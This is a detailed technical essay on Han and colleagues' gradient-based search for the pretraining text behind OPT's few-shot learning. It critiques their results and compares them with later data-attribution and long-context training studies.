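Han and colleagues repeat the selection to reduce noise. They also mention a problem from the earlier BERT research, in which a single round may choose text associated with only one of the task's classes. Suppose the first 400 instances mostly push OPT towards calling film reviews positive. After training on them, the model does well on positive reviews and badly on negative ones, so the negative reviews dominate the new task gradient. The next round should favour text that pushes OPT towards calling reviews negative.

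### Tasks, text and cost

Han and colleagues took 48 classification tasks from Natural Instructions v2, a public collection, kept the 17 on which solved examples improved OPT's performance by at least 10 per cent, and chose six of those as typical. The six tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and of tweets (Sentiment 140), sorting news by topic (AG News), judging whether a story is coherent (Story Cloze), separating spam from ordinary text messages (SMS Spam), and judging whether an answer to a question is right (TweetQA). They ran a separate search for each task, guided by 500 prompts for that task.

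The searches covered 2.5 million instances of 2,048 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 3 per cent of OPT's 180 billion pretraining tokens, so most of the pretraining data could not be selected.

Searching even this sample for one task's supportive data took Han and colleagues about a week on 32 Nvidia V100 graphics processors. At that rate, searching OPT's full corpus would take around eight months per task.

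To save compute, ORCA-ICL calculated one gradient for every four instances and gave all four the same score. In effect, it chose the best 100 four-instance blocks (8,192 tokens each) in each round, not the best 400 instances. A block may have been selected for one strong text even if the other three were weak, and a strong text may have been missed because of the other three in its block. The selected set is probably a mixture of supportive text and filler, which would make supportive text look less different from random text than it is.

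### The continued-pretraining test

A high cosine only predicts that training on a text will help. Han and colleagues checked this prediction with a continued-pretraining test, in which they trained the original model on the selected instances for one pass and measured its few-shot accuracy. They did the same with equal amounts of randomly chosen pretraining text, using five random samples for each amount. The table gives the results in per cent for models tested on the same task that guided the search. The last column shows the average and standard deviation over the five random samples.

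| Task | Original model | After selected text | After random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.47 | 83.15 | 75.87 ± 1.64 |
| AG News | 74.12 | 75.40 | 73.77 ± 0.41 |
| Story Cloze | 66.09 | 67.47 | 65.25 ± 1.52 |
| SMS Spam | 45.07 | 64.69 | 46.55 ± 4.24 |
| Sentiment 140 | 67.23 | 66.66 | 66.00 ± 1.41 |
| TweetQA | 62.36 | 61.31 | 61.33 ± 0.80 |

Han and colleagues count a selection as effective if it beats the random average by more than one standard deviation, and four of the six do. The gain on SST-2 is over 7 points, which is large for at most 125 small updates on text the model may well have seen before. The gain on AG News is under 2 points, but it still meets the criterion because the random samples varied so little. Story Cloze meets it by a small margin. On Sentiment 140 and TweetQA, the selected text left the model slightly worse than it was at the start.

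Training on random text lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks, so part of the selected text's advantage over random text reflects that small drop. On Story Cloze, for example, the model trained on selected text scored 2.2 points higher than the one trained on random text, but only 1.4 points higher than the original model.

The improvement of "up to 18%" in the paper's abstract comes from SMS Spam, which is also the hardest result to interpret. OPT scored 45.07 on this task with solved examples and 44.41 without them, a gain of less than a point, which doesn't fit the rule Han and colleagues used to choose their tasks. Both scores are also below the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random between two labels. The model may simply favour the wrong label, and a little training could correct this without making it any better at learning from examples. Separate accuracies for spam and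 ordinary messages would help to show whether this happened. I'd put more weight on SST-2, where the original model already used its examples well and still improved.

### Testing without examples

Han and colleagues tested the same trained models on prompts without examples to check that the selected text had not simply taught OPT more about each task's subject matter.

Zero-shot accuracy changed little. On SST-2 it went from 46.82 to 46.83, while the few-shot score rose by nearly 8 points. The largest zero-shot gain was on Story Cloze, from 50.43 to 51.39, and AG News fell from 46.14 to 44.05. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the text made the model better at these tasks under any kind of prompt.

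The test without examples is less decisive about task knowledge. The prompts had no written instructions, so without examples they gave the model little idea of what to do. Accuracy on the five two-way tasks was between 44 and 56 per cent, close to chance. If the selected text did improve OPT's grasp of sentiment, a model that couldn't tell the question was about sentiment would show the improvement only once examples had made the task clear. AG News is the most informative case, because 46 per cent is well above chance with four topics, and accuracy there fell by 2 points without examples. But the few-shot gain on AG News was also small. Han and colleagues report no random-text comparison for prompts without examples, so it's unclear how much of the fall is ordinary variation.

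### Transfer between tasks

If ORCA-ICL finds text that supports a general ability to use examples, the text selected for one task should help with others too. Han and colleagues tested every selection on all six tasks. For five of the six source tasks, the selected text beat random text by more than one standard deviation on at least three tasks, counting the source task.

The text selected for AG News transferred best. It raised the SST-2 score to 79.04, compared with 74.99 for random text, and the SMS Spam score to 59.24, compared with 46.55. It also helped on Story Cloze and Sentiment 140. The text selected for SMS Spam helped a little on Story Cloze and TweetQA but did worse than random text on SST-2, AG News and Sentiment 140. The text selected for TweetQA helped only on SST-2. Han and colleagues suggest that TweetQA depends on facts, which are harder to carry over from an example to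 a new input than signs of sentiment.

They conclude that some of the behaviour is specific to a task, but the text selected for a task gave the best result on that task in only three of the six cases. On Sentiment 140, the text selected for Story Cloze gave 69.92 and the text selected for SST-2 gave 69.03, compared with 66.66 for the text selected for Sentiment 140 itself. On TweetQA, the task's own selection came last.

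The different searches may all find text that supports a shared ability, with some tasks providing a cleaner gradient for finding it than others. Alternatively, many of the differences may be noise. A shared ability would explain why the AG News selection did so well on other tasks, but not why the SMS Spam selection hurt performance.

### Weaknesses in the design

The most serious problem is how Han and colleagues chose the number of rounds. ORCA-ICL can stop after one to five rounds, and they report the result from whichever number worked best. The published averages for random text imply that they made this choice separately for every combination of source task and test task. They seem to have based it on the test results rather than on separate data. This favors the selected set over random text, whose average comes from the amount of text that worked best for the selected set.

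If the selected text were no better than random text, a single result would still beat the random average by more than one standard deviation about 16 per cent of the time, and the best of five independent results would do so about 58 per cent of the time. The five results here aren't independent, because each set contains the sets before it, so the true figure lies between the two. In the study, 20 of the 36 combinations (56 per cent) beat the random average by that margin. This count alone is therefore weak evidence that the selected text is better than random text.

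The size of the largest gains is better evidence. With text selected for each task, results on SST-2, AG News and SMS Spam were all about four standard deviations above those with random text, and choosing the best of five would rarely produce that. But a standard deviation from five samples is only a rough estimate. The selected text had only one training run for each number of rounds, so nobody knows how much its results would vary if the search were repeated with different guiding examples.

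The comparison also has some smaller problems. Han and colleagues evaluated each task on its full dataset, which seems to include the 500 inputs that guided the search. The model never trained on those inputs, so the advantage is probably slight, and it can't affect the tests on other tasks. The cosine score also doesn't account for Adam, the optimiser the researchers used for training.

Random text is also a weak baseline. Outperforming it shows that the selected text differs from the corpus average in some useful way, but a filter that needs much less compute might have found equally useful text. Han and colleagues did not compare ORCA-ICL with a keyword search, for example, or with text chosen for an unrelated query. They also didn't test whether the lowest-scoring text harms performance, as the theory behind the score predicts.

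Finally, the test measures only how further training on the selected text would affect the finished model. Han and colleagues propose repeating the search at earlier checkpoints, which would multiply an already large amount of computation.

### Later tests of the same idea

Nobody appears to have repeated the ORCA-ICL experiment on a newer model, but later researchers have tested several of its assumptions, mostly with different queries.

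The most basic assumption is that matching gradients predict what training will do. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*. They took 25,000 short pieces of pretraining text, trained a model on each piece for a single step, and measured how the step changed the probability of the right answers to a set of instructions. The ranking by actual effect correlated with the ranking by gradient dot product at 0.65 for Pythia-1B and 0.63 for Llama-3.2-3B. So gradients are a useful but far from complete guide to the effect of even one step. They also tried a score that takes less compute and needs no gradients, in which they put the text in the prompt and measured whether the right answer became more likely. On pretraining text, this score's correlation with the other two measures was at most 0.12.

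Research on fine-tuning, the later stage of training on chosen tasks or instructions, includes a more thorough version of the continued-pretraining test. In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) ranked nearly 200,000 instruction examples by how well their gradients matched a task, divided the ranking into ten equal bands, and trained a separate model on the top 500 examples from each band. If the score works, the loss on the task should rise steadily from the best band to the worst. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation between a band's position and the loss averaged 0.86. *LESSER* uses only the gradient of the model's output layer, but an older method that uses gradients from throughout the model gave a similar result. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) also reports that the gradient-based distance between the selected data and the task strongly predicts performance.

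This is encouraging for the general approach, although instruction examples resemble their target tasks much more than football arguments resemble few-shot prompts. Zhang and colleagues also found that output-layer gradients and fuller gradients often ranked individual examples differently, yet the sets selected by the two methods had partly aligned gradients and trained models to similar accuracy. A successful continued-pretraining test therefore supports the selected set as a whole, but doesn't confirm that each text belongs in it.

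The output-layer method also needs only a forward pass, which Zhang and colleagues estimate cuts the computation for scoring fine-tuning data by a factor of 9.7. If the method worked equally well for few-shot prompts and pretraining text, a search like ORCA-ICL could cover far more of a corpus with the same amount of computation.

Other results are less favourable to gradient matching. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, used the cosine between gradients to select pretraining text for a model with 1 billion weights, then trained the model on 100,000 selected examples. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 47.56 per cent, against 46.73 for random text. When training started from a later checkpoint, it was 50.26 against 49.83. A simple keyword search scored practically the same, 47.49 and 50.26, with about a tenth of the computation. These were the best results over several settings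 of how strictly the selection followed the scores, and with poor settings the selected text could do worse than random text.

In a fine-tuning test with Llama 3 8B, where a single task guided each selection, selecting data by the same score gave slightly worse results than random selection on all three tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model reached 58.4 per cent with data selected by the score and averaged 60.2 per cent with random data.

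*DATE-LM* makes Han and colleagues' largest gains look unusual and shows why the missing comparison with a keyword search matters. It is not a replication of ORCA-ICL, however, because its queries weren't built to isolate the use of examples, and its pretraining test measured general performance rather than performance on the guiding task.

In the closest later experiment on few-shot ability itself, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) corrupted training text instead of adding more. Their paper, *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, examines pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". To find these pairs, they trained a model for one step on earlier phrases and checked whether a later phrase became easier to predict. They then replaced the last token of each matching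 later phrase with a random token and continued training GPT-2 models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text.

Few-shot accuracy, measured as the margin over guessing, fell by 51 per cent on average, compared with only 1.5 per cent when the same number of tokens was replaced at random. To control for task knowledge, the researchers also fine-tuned every model on 128 examples of each task. This is a better control than prompts without examples because it leaves no doubt about what the model should do. The fine-tuned models had almost the same accuracy with either kind of damage. The largest scored 62.4 per cent with the targeted damage and 62.1 per cent with the random damage. The targeted damage therefore seems to impair the models' use of examples in the prompt rather than their ability to do the tasks.

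This effect is larger and more consistent across tasks than the gains from ORCA-ICL, but the experiment is also harsher, because training on random tokens in place of the expected ones teaches a model that patterns in a passage don't continue. Chen and colleagues chose this method because skipping those tokens would have left the existing ability intact. Like Han and colleagues, they started from models that were already trained, so they show that text can strengthen or weaken few-shot ability after training, but not which text created it.

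Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, addressed that question more directly by intervening while the ability was forming. They retrained small Pythia models through the period when induction heads appear, removing or repeating the text with the highest influence on those heads. Removing this text delayed the heads, repeating it made them appear earlier, and in-context learning changed along with them. Removing or repeating random text had no such effect. The largest model they retrained has 160 million weights, about a fortieth as many as the OPT model that Han and colleagues studied.

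## What the retrieved documents look like

For the SMS Spam task, the search retrieved, among other texts, an article about a Samsung virtual-reality headset. Han and colleagues print part of it beside part of a random instance, a news report about arrests in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh. Neither text is about spam. The headset article repeats uncommon words, such as "VR", "Odyssey" and "AMOLED" (a type of screen), and the researchers suggest that a model could learn to copy from context by predicting them. But the camp report also repeats words, and "refugees" appears three times in five sentences.

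Han and colleagues concede that such patterns are sparse, noisy and hard to judge by reading. They therefore used statistics to compare the selected texts with random ones on subject matter, how evenly tokens are distributed in each text, and how much distant context helps a model predict the text.

### Subject matter

If a prompt's examples mainly help a model find knowledge it already has, supportive text should match the task's domain, but it need not if the examples give the model something to copy. Han and colleagues tested this with a similarity score that *MAUVE* (2021) introduced for comparing machine-written text with human text.

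To calculate the score, a language model (here RoBERTa) converts every text into a vector, and an algorithm groups similar vectors into clusters. $P$ lists the share of the first collection's texts in each cluster, and $Q$ does the same for the second. The calculation measures how far each list is from a mixture of the two, $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, for many values of $\lambda$, and combines the results into a number between 0 and 1, with identical collections scoring 1.

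In an invented example with two clusters, entertainment and everything else, suppose the entertainment cluster contains 90 per cent of the task's film reviews, 10 per cent of random pretraining text and 30 per cent of selected text. The average divergence of the task data and the random text from an even mixture of the two is 0.37 nats. For the task data and the selected text, it is 0.21 nats. The selected text is closer to the task data, so its MAUVE score would be higher. Han and colleagues report the selected text's score minus the random text's score, which would be positive here.

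In the real data, the selected text was not significantly more or less similar to the task than random text on five of the six tasks, based on 95 per cent confidence intervals from 32 random seeds. On SST-2, the film-review task, the selected text was less similar to the task than random text was.

The SST-2 result is the most informative because SST-2 also showed the most convincing gain in few-shot accuracy. Text that resembled film reviews less than average still made OPT better at judging them from examples. Han and colleagues infer that the text supports a "meta ability" to learn from context, whatever the subject. They add that Shin and colleagues (2022), who compared whole corpora, also found that pretraining on a corpus related to a task doesn't always produce good few-shot performance on it.

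This is moderate evidence against the prediction that supportive text shares the task's domain. It is only weak evidence for copying, because a model might instead use the examples to locate a familiar format, as Min and colleagues' results suggest. In that case, too, the supportive text would not match the task's subject matter.

The measure may also be too coarse to detect a modest match. SST-2 consists of single sentences, while each pretraining instance has 2,048 tokens of mostly web text. If the selected and random text are both very unlike the task data, both scores will be close to zero and can differ only slightly. RoBERTa also takes at most 512 tokens at a time, a quarter of an instance, so one vector could easily miss a relevant passage. The score can detect some differences, since the result on SST-2 was significant. Mixing known film reviews into random text would have shown how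 many reviews it takes to raise the score.

### Rare tokens

A few words make up much of any ordinary text, and most of the others appear once or twice. Zipf's law describes this pattern. If $r$ is a token's rank, with 1 for the most frequent, its frequency is roughly

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the Zipf coefficient. Han and colleagues estimated it separately for each instance by fitting a line to log frequency against log rank and taking the negative of the slope. The higher the coefficient, the more a few tokens dominate the instance.

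The table shows the coefficient for four invented texts, each 12 tokens long.

| Invented text | How often each distinct token appears | Zipf coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One token dominates | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 1.22 |
| More evenly spread | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.66 |
| No repetition | 12 tokens, once each | 0 |
| Nothing but repetition | 4, 4, 4 | 0 |

The average coefficient was significantly lower for supportive text than for random text on all six tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that more of the supportive text consists of rare, "long-tail" tokens.

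The agreement across the six tasks is limited evidence, because two of them are Sentiment 140 and TweetQA, where the selected text did no better than random text on the task that guided the search. The search therefore selected text with a low coefficient for every task, even when that text didn't help. The searches also covered the same 2.5 million instances and may have chosen some of the same ones. With 2,000 instances in each group, even a small average difference can be statistically significant.

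The coefficient is also an indirect measure of rare tokens, because it ranks tokens by how often they appear within one instance, not by how common they are in the language. Replacing every "cat" in a text with "ocelot" leaves the coefficient unchanged, provided each word is a single token. The last two rows of the table also show that a text that never repeats a token has the same coefficient as one that consists only of the same three tokens repeated, although the two should have opposite effects on a model learning to copy.

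This ambiguity has led to contradictory interpretations. Han and colleagues write that supportive text has lower overall "burstiness", the tendency of a word to occur in clusters. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) use the same coefficient in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, but interpret a lower value as more burstiness.

Zhao and colleagues studied how developers fill a model's context window, the fixed length of text it processes at once. Documents are often shorter than the window, so training software joins several together. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 150 billion tokens, using the same documents each time but grouping them differently. They measured few-shot accuracy on seven classification datasets. The table gives their results for windows of 2,048 tokens.

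| How the model saw its documents | Zipf coefficient | Few-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents joined | 2.122 | 63.54 |
| Random documents from one source joined | 2.119 | 65.02 |
| Related documents joined | 2.107 | 70.91 |
| Each document read separately | 2.119 | 70.52 |

Grouping related documents lowered the coefficient even though the training data as a whole contained the same rare words. A lower coefficient can therefore mean that rare words are gathered in fewer windows, not necessarily that there are more of them. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this gathering by counting how many windows contained each token. The windows of related documents also had slightly fewer distinct two-token sequences, so they were a little more repetitive.

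The supportive text in OPT's data could be more bursty than average in the same way. The headset article repeats uncommon words, which fits this interpretation better than the claim of lower burstiness. The last row of the table also gives reason to doubt that the coefficient causes few-shot ability. When the model read each document separately, accuracy was 5.5 points higher than with random documents from one source, although the coefficient was the same.

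### Comparison with synthetic image data

Han and colleagues measured token frequencies partly to see whether a result from synthetic data also held for real text. For *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues had trained small models on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled images, followed by a ninth for the model to label. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the label or copy it from earlier in the sequence.

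The test used characters that the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the model could answer only by using the context. Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning improved with more bursty sequences in training and with more kinds of character. They raised the number of kinds from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many kinds of character, probably because a model rarely sees any one character when there are thousands, which makes its label hard to memorise, while burstiness ensures that the answer is often in the sequence.

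The two studies agree about rare items. Chan and colleagues also varied the Zipf exponent of their training data and found that a more skewed distribution weakened in-context learning. The flatter distributions in supportive text are consistent with this finding, although Chan and colleagues' exponent describes a whole dataset and Han and colleagues' coefficient describes a single instance. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, an exponent of about 1 was still useful because it let one model both memorise common characters and learn new ones from context.

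There is no such agreement about burstiness. Han and colleagues summarise the earlier result as a benefit of "a skewed class distribution (high burstiness)", but Chan and colleagues varied skew and burstiness separately and found that they had opposite effects. The Zipf coefficient can't distinguish repetition from variety, so the OPT study neither confirms nor contradicts the importance of burstiness. A direct test would count how often a token that is rare in the corpus reappears within an instance.

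Experiments on induction heads, the components that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, suggest that whether tokens reappear matters more than how rare they are. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained two-layer language models on web text and varied the share of windows that contained a repeated pair of tokens. A higher share produced stronger induction heads, and none formed when the share was 30 per cent. In artificial data, whether the heads formed depended mostly on the frequency and reliability of the repeated pairs, and the overall distribution of token frequencies mattered only in borderline cases. However, earlier experiments showed that induction heads account for only part of few-shot ability.

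Rarer training data isn't always better. Azizian and Hasan proved, for a broad mathematical model of in-context learning, that training on a distribution with more unusual tasks makes it easier to identify an unfamiliar task but harder to generalise from limited training data. Their experiments on numerical sequences supported this. The result concerns rare tasks, and a text full of rare words doesn't necessarily contain a rare task.

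### Gain from long context

The examples in a few-shot prompt can be hundreds of tokens away from the answer. Han and colleagues therefore expected supportive text to differ from random text in how much a model benefits from distant context. They measured this as information gain, the fall in the loss on a token $w_i$ when the model sees a long context of length $l$ instead of a short one of length $s$:

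$$\text{IG}(l,s) = -\log p(w_i \mid \text{short context}) + \log p(w_i \mid \text{long context})$$

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1 with the short context and 0.2 with the long one. The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61 nats, a gain of 0.69. If the long context instead lowers the probability to 0.05, the gain is −0.69.

Han and colleagues cut each instance into blocks and limited each token's context to the earlier tokens in its block, because giving every token a context of exactly the same length would take too much computation. For the short context, they used blocks of 256 tokens, which give an average context of about 128 tokens. For the long context, they used blocks of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens (a whole instance), which give averages of about 256, 512 and 1,024.

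The probabilities came from a separate model, OPT-1.3B, so that the measure would describe the text rather than the model whose few-shot ability was being studied. For all six tasks, supportive text gained less from long context than random text did, and the gap widened as the long context grew. The smaller OPT-350M showed a similar trend.

This result is surprising. Few-shot learning depends on distant context, so one would expect the most helpful training text to be text where distant context is especially useful.

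Han and colleagues suggest that supportive text contains "confounding spans", earlier passages that look relevant but point to the wrong continuation. To predict the next token, the model has to identify which parts of the context matter. A few-shot prompt poses a similar problem because most of its examples may belong to the wrong class. In the news prompt, a model labelling the headline about Apple has to use the example about Microsoft and ignore the one about the White House.

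### Distracting context or irrelevant context

A low average gain doesn't show that a text contains distracting passages. Suppose distant context raises the loss on two tokens by 0.69 nats each and lowers it by the same amount on two others. The average gain is zero, just as it would be if distant context had no effect on any of the four tokens. Only the first case could give a model practice at choosing between relevant and misleading context. The spread of gains across tokens would help to distinguish the two cases, but Han and colleagues report only averages. They acknowledge in a footnote that distant context can simply be irrelevant, which would make a text "challenging in a useless way".

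Joined documents are one likely source of irrelevant context. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard practice of filling a window with randomly chosen documents, and lists OPT among the models trained this way. The earlier documents in such a window don't help the model predict the next one. A long article that fills a whole window may keep referring to things mentioned a thousand tokens earlier. But if the window holds eight unrelated forum posts of 256 tokens each, everything relevant is in the current post, so a longer context adds almost nothing.

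If the selected instances contained more short documents than the random ones, that would also explain why the gap widened with context length. Random text would keep gaining as the context grew, while selected text would stop gaining at the document boundaries. Distracting passages could produce the same pattern, because a longer context has room for more of them.

Unrelated documents can also draw a model's attention away from the relevant text. Zhao and colleagues put 256 tokens of one random document in front of another and measured how much attention went to the first while models processed the second. At the 256th token of the second document, models trained on joined documents still put roughly half their attention on the unrelated text, on average.

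Zhao and colleagues found that a model that read each document separately scored 70.52 per cent, compared with 63.54 for one trained on random documents joined together. With windows of 8,192 tokens, the scores were 71.23 and 62.43. If learning to ignore unrelated text were good practice for few-shot prompts, the model that never had to do so should have scored lower. The results are good evidence that distraction from unrelated documents doesn't build few-shot ability. They don't rule out a benefit from distracting passages within one document, which are closer to what a prompt contains.

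However, joined documents may not account for the low Zipf coefficients. In Zhao and colleagues' data, windows of random documents had slightly higher coefficients than windows of related ones, whereas supportive text had lower coefficients than random text. The comparison is indirect because Zhao and colleagues varied how related the documents were, not how many each window contained.

Other explanations are possible. When a text is easy to predict from nearby words, distant words can't improve the predictions much. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, even a perfect prediction would reduce the loss by only 0.11 nats. The result also depends on the scoring model, and OPT-1.3B may have missed connections that a stronger model would use.

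Counting the documents in each selected and random instance would do much to settle the question, as would recalculating the gain without letting context cross document boundaries. Neither check requires training a model. Without them, irrelevant context is the simpler explanation, but it doesn't explain why training on the selected text improved accuracy on tasks such as SST-2. The useful material might be within the short documents, and the weak connections between them might be a side effect of how OPT's developers filled the windows.

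### Training on data with these properties

Han and colleagues describe their three findings as mainly correlational. The supportive text may help because of some other property that tends to accompany an even spread of tokens and low information gain. They propose constructing or selecting training data with more rare tokens, or with distant context that is hard to use, and testing whether few-shot ability improves.

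No published experiment seems to have done this with low information gain. Several groups have instead increased the amount of useful distant context, and few-shot performance has generally improved. Shi and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 306 billion tokens of web text, ordering the documents so that each window contained related ones. They compared these with standard models trained on the same documents in random order. With 32 examples in the prompt, average accuracy on seven classification datasets rose from 66.0 to 71.3 per cent, including a rise from 83.7 to 93.2 on SST-2 and from 68.3 to 76.0 on AG News. The content of the documents can't explain the difference, since both kinds of model saw the same ones.

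The grouping method also mattered. When Shi and colleagues simply put each document next to its nearest neighbours, popular documents could appear in many windows, and average accuracy fell to 61.8 per cent, below the standard model's. They attribute the drop to repeated data and a smaller variety of documents.

Chen and colleagues corrupted GPT-2's training text to find out what supports few-shot ability. In an additional test, they identified tokens that became much easier to predict when the model could see the whole preceding context instead of at most 12 tokens. This measure is almost the same as Han and colleagues' information gain, but its short context is shorter. They excluded tokens in parallel structures, the pairs of similarly patterned phrases that were their main interest, and replaced the remaining high-gain tokens with random ones. Few-shot accuracy fell by 17.5 per cent,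 compared with 1.5 per cent when they replaced randomly chosen tokens.

High-gain tokens therefore contribute to few-shot ability, though less than parallel structures, which caused a drop of 51 per cent when corrupted. The phrases in a parallel structure were 343 tokens apart on average, so at least some of these structures probably add to information gain over long contexts. It is hard to see why text that supports few-shot ability would have less of this kind of gain than random text. Chen and colleagues also wrote that it is unclear how the finding about long-tail tokens relates to parallel structures.

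Developers who want models to handle very long inputs also select text with a high information gain. In *Beyond Length*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2025) observe that models can predict most passages in long documents from nearby text alone. They compared a model's predictions with long and short contexts and kept the text where the long context improved predictions most. When they used this text to extend Llama-3-8B's context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, its results on three long-context benchmarks improved substantially.

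A more controlled comparison gave similar results. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 6 billion tokens of long documents, changing only how they chose the documents. Their best method kept documents in which more than 5 per cent of the tokens became much easier to predict with long context. On HELMET, a long-context benchmark, the model averaged 55.59 over three training runs, compared with 51.05 for randomly chosen long documents. Deng and colleagues' method scored 53.37.

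Most of that improvement came from tasks other than few-shot learning. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, accuracy at finding stated information rose from 62.8 to 83.5 per cent in a single run, while the in-context learning score rose by only about 2 points. Training on text with useful distant context seems to improve mainly retrieval.

The benefit also depends on how strictly developers select documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes several filters based on tokens that need long context. One dropped the 20 per cent of documents with the fewest such tokens, and another dropped the top and bottom 20 per cent. None outperformed a simple filter based on how well each document compresses. Jia and colleagues obtained a similar result when they kept the middle 60 per cent, and found an advantage only when they kept the documents with the highest share of these tokens.

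These experiments don't strictly contradict the OPT result, because the setups differed. Han and colleagues used windows of 2,048 tokens and trained a finished model for at most 125 updates. Shi and colleagues trained models from scratch, Chen and colleagues continued training finished models on corrupted text, and the long-context studies used inputs many times longer. But the results make it unwise to choose text for its low information gain, since the available tests all support choosing text with useful distant context.

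Researchers could run a small test of the OPT findings by selecting 2,000 instances for low Zipf coefficient and low information gain, without using gradients, and training OPT-6.7B on them as Han and colleagues did. If few-shot accuracy rose as much as it did with the gradient-selected text, these properties, or something closely tied to them, would explain the benefit. If it didn't, the benefit must come from something else in the gradient-selected text.

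## Whether the scoring method itself favours rare and difficult text

Rare words are usually hard to predict, and tokens that a model predicts badly tend to contribute more to a text's gradient. A gradient search might therefore return text with many rare tokens whatever ability the researchers were tracing. If so, the flatter token frequencies that Han and colleagues found in supportive text may partly reflect how they scored it.

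### How a token's probability sets its weight

Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to the token that really comes next. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\log p$. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which compares the right token with all its rivals together. The gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's weights are

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{LO}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

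and dividing one by the other gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{LO}}$$

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients for a token point the same way, but the cross-entropy gradient is $1-p$ times as long, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. This factor is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05. If two such tokens have equally long log-odds gradients, the badly predicted one has a cross-entropy gradient 95 times as long as the other's.

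Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that log-odds gradients have roughly equal lengths near the model's output. With respect to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, their length is always between 1 and about 1.41, so nearly all the variation in the cross-entropy gradient's length comes from $1-p$. Gradients with respect to the weights can vary more in length, because the same weight affects some predictions more than others.

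If the model gives 90 tokens of a 100-token text a probability of 0.99 and the other ten a probability of 0.05, the 90 easy tokens have a combined weight of 0.9. The ten hard tokens have a combined weight of 9.5, so a tenth of the text supplies 91 per cent of the total weight.

How hard a token is to predict depends on its context as well as its rarity. An unusual surname may be easy to predict on its third appearance, and "the" may be hard to predict where a sentence could continue in many ways. But the first appearance of a rare word is nearly always hard to predict, so a text with many different rare words will have many heavily weighted tokens.

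### What cosine similarity leaves unchanged

Cosine similarity, the score Han and colleagues used, divides every token's contribution to a text's gradient by the same number, so the ratio of 95 to 1 within a text doesn't change.

Suppose a text has only two tokens, one useful and one irrelevant. The useful token's log-odds gradient is $(1, 0)$, the same as the query's, and the irrelevant token's is $(0, 1)$.

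| Probability of useful token | Probability of irrelevant token | Cosine with cross-entropy | Cosine with log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The last two rows have the same score, so cosine similarity doesn't reward a text for being difficult throughout. The first two rows show that a text scores well if the model still predicts its useful tokens poorly, but almost drops out of the ranking if the model predicts those tokens well and irrelevant ones poorly.

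Researchers commonly apply this kind of correction to whole texts. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scales gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones don't dominate. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) divides by the size of each training sentence's gradient for the same reason. Neither correction changes the relative weight of tokens within a text.

The weighting also affects the query, which is the summed gradient of the few-shot prompts. A prompt where OPT gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 counted for very little compared with one where it gave 0.05. The sum therefore mostly reflects how to correct the finished model's remaining errors. Text that could correct those errors may differ from the text that taught the model to answer the other prompts.

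### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Testing whether the weighting matters in practice requires a case where researchers know which texts taught the model something. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents they supplied.

In the first task, each fact concerns a made-up function that returns the same made-up value for every input. A language model wrote the documents about each function in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The query has the form "The output of f7(67) is", a phrasing that Yu and colleagues banned from those documents. In a harder version, they added one distractor for every real document. Each distractor is a single line that copies the query's wording and ends in the right value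 but describes a different function.

In the second task, a depot sends each item to one of two queues. With luggage, for example, a suitcase goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar if it doesn't. Whether it is torn, heavy or locked makes no difference. The queries use new words for the items and new combinations of properties, so the model has to apply the rule.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents about each fact. For a fact with $N$ documents, they measured recall, the share of the $N$ highest-ranked documents that were about that fact. With 50 functions and no distractors, a random ranking would score 0.02. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 for TRAK, which compresses gradients before comparing them, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC influence functions. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. A keyword search found nearly all the right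 documents throughout, helped by each function having a unique name.

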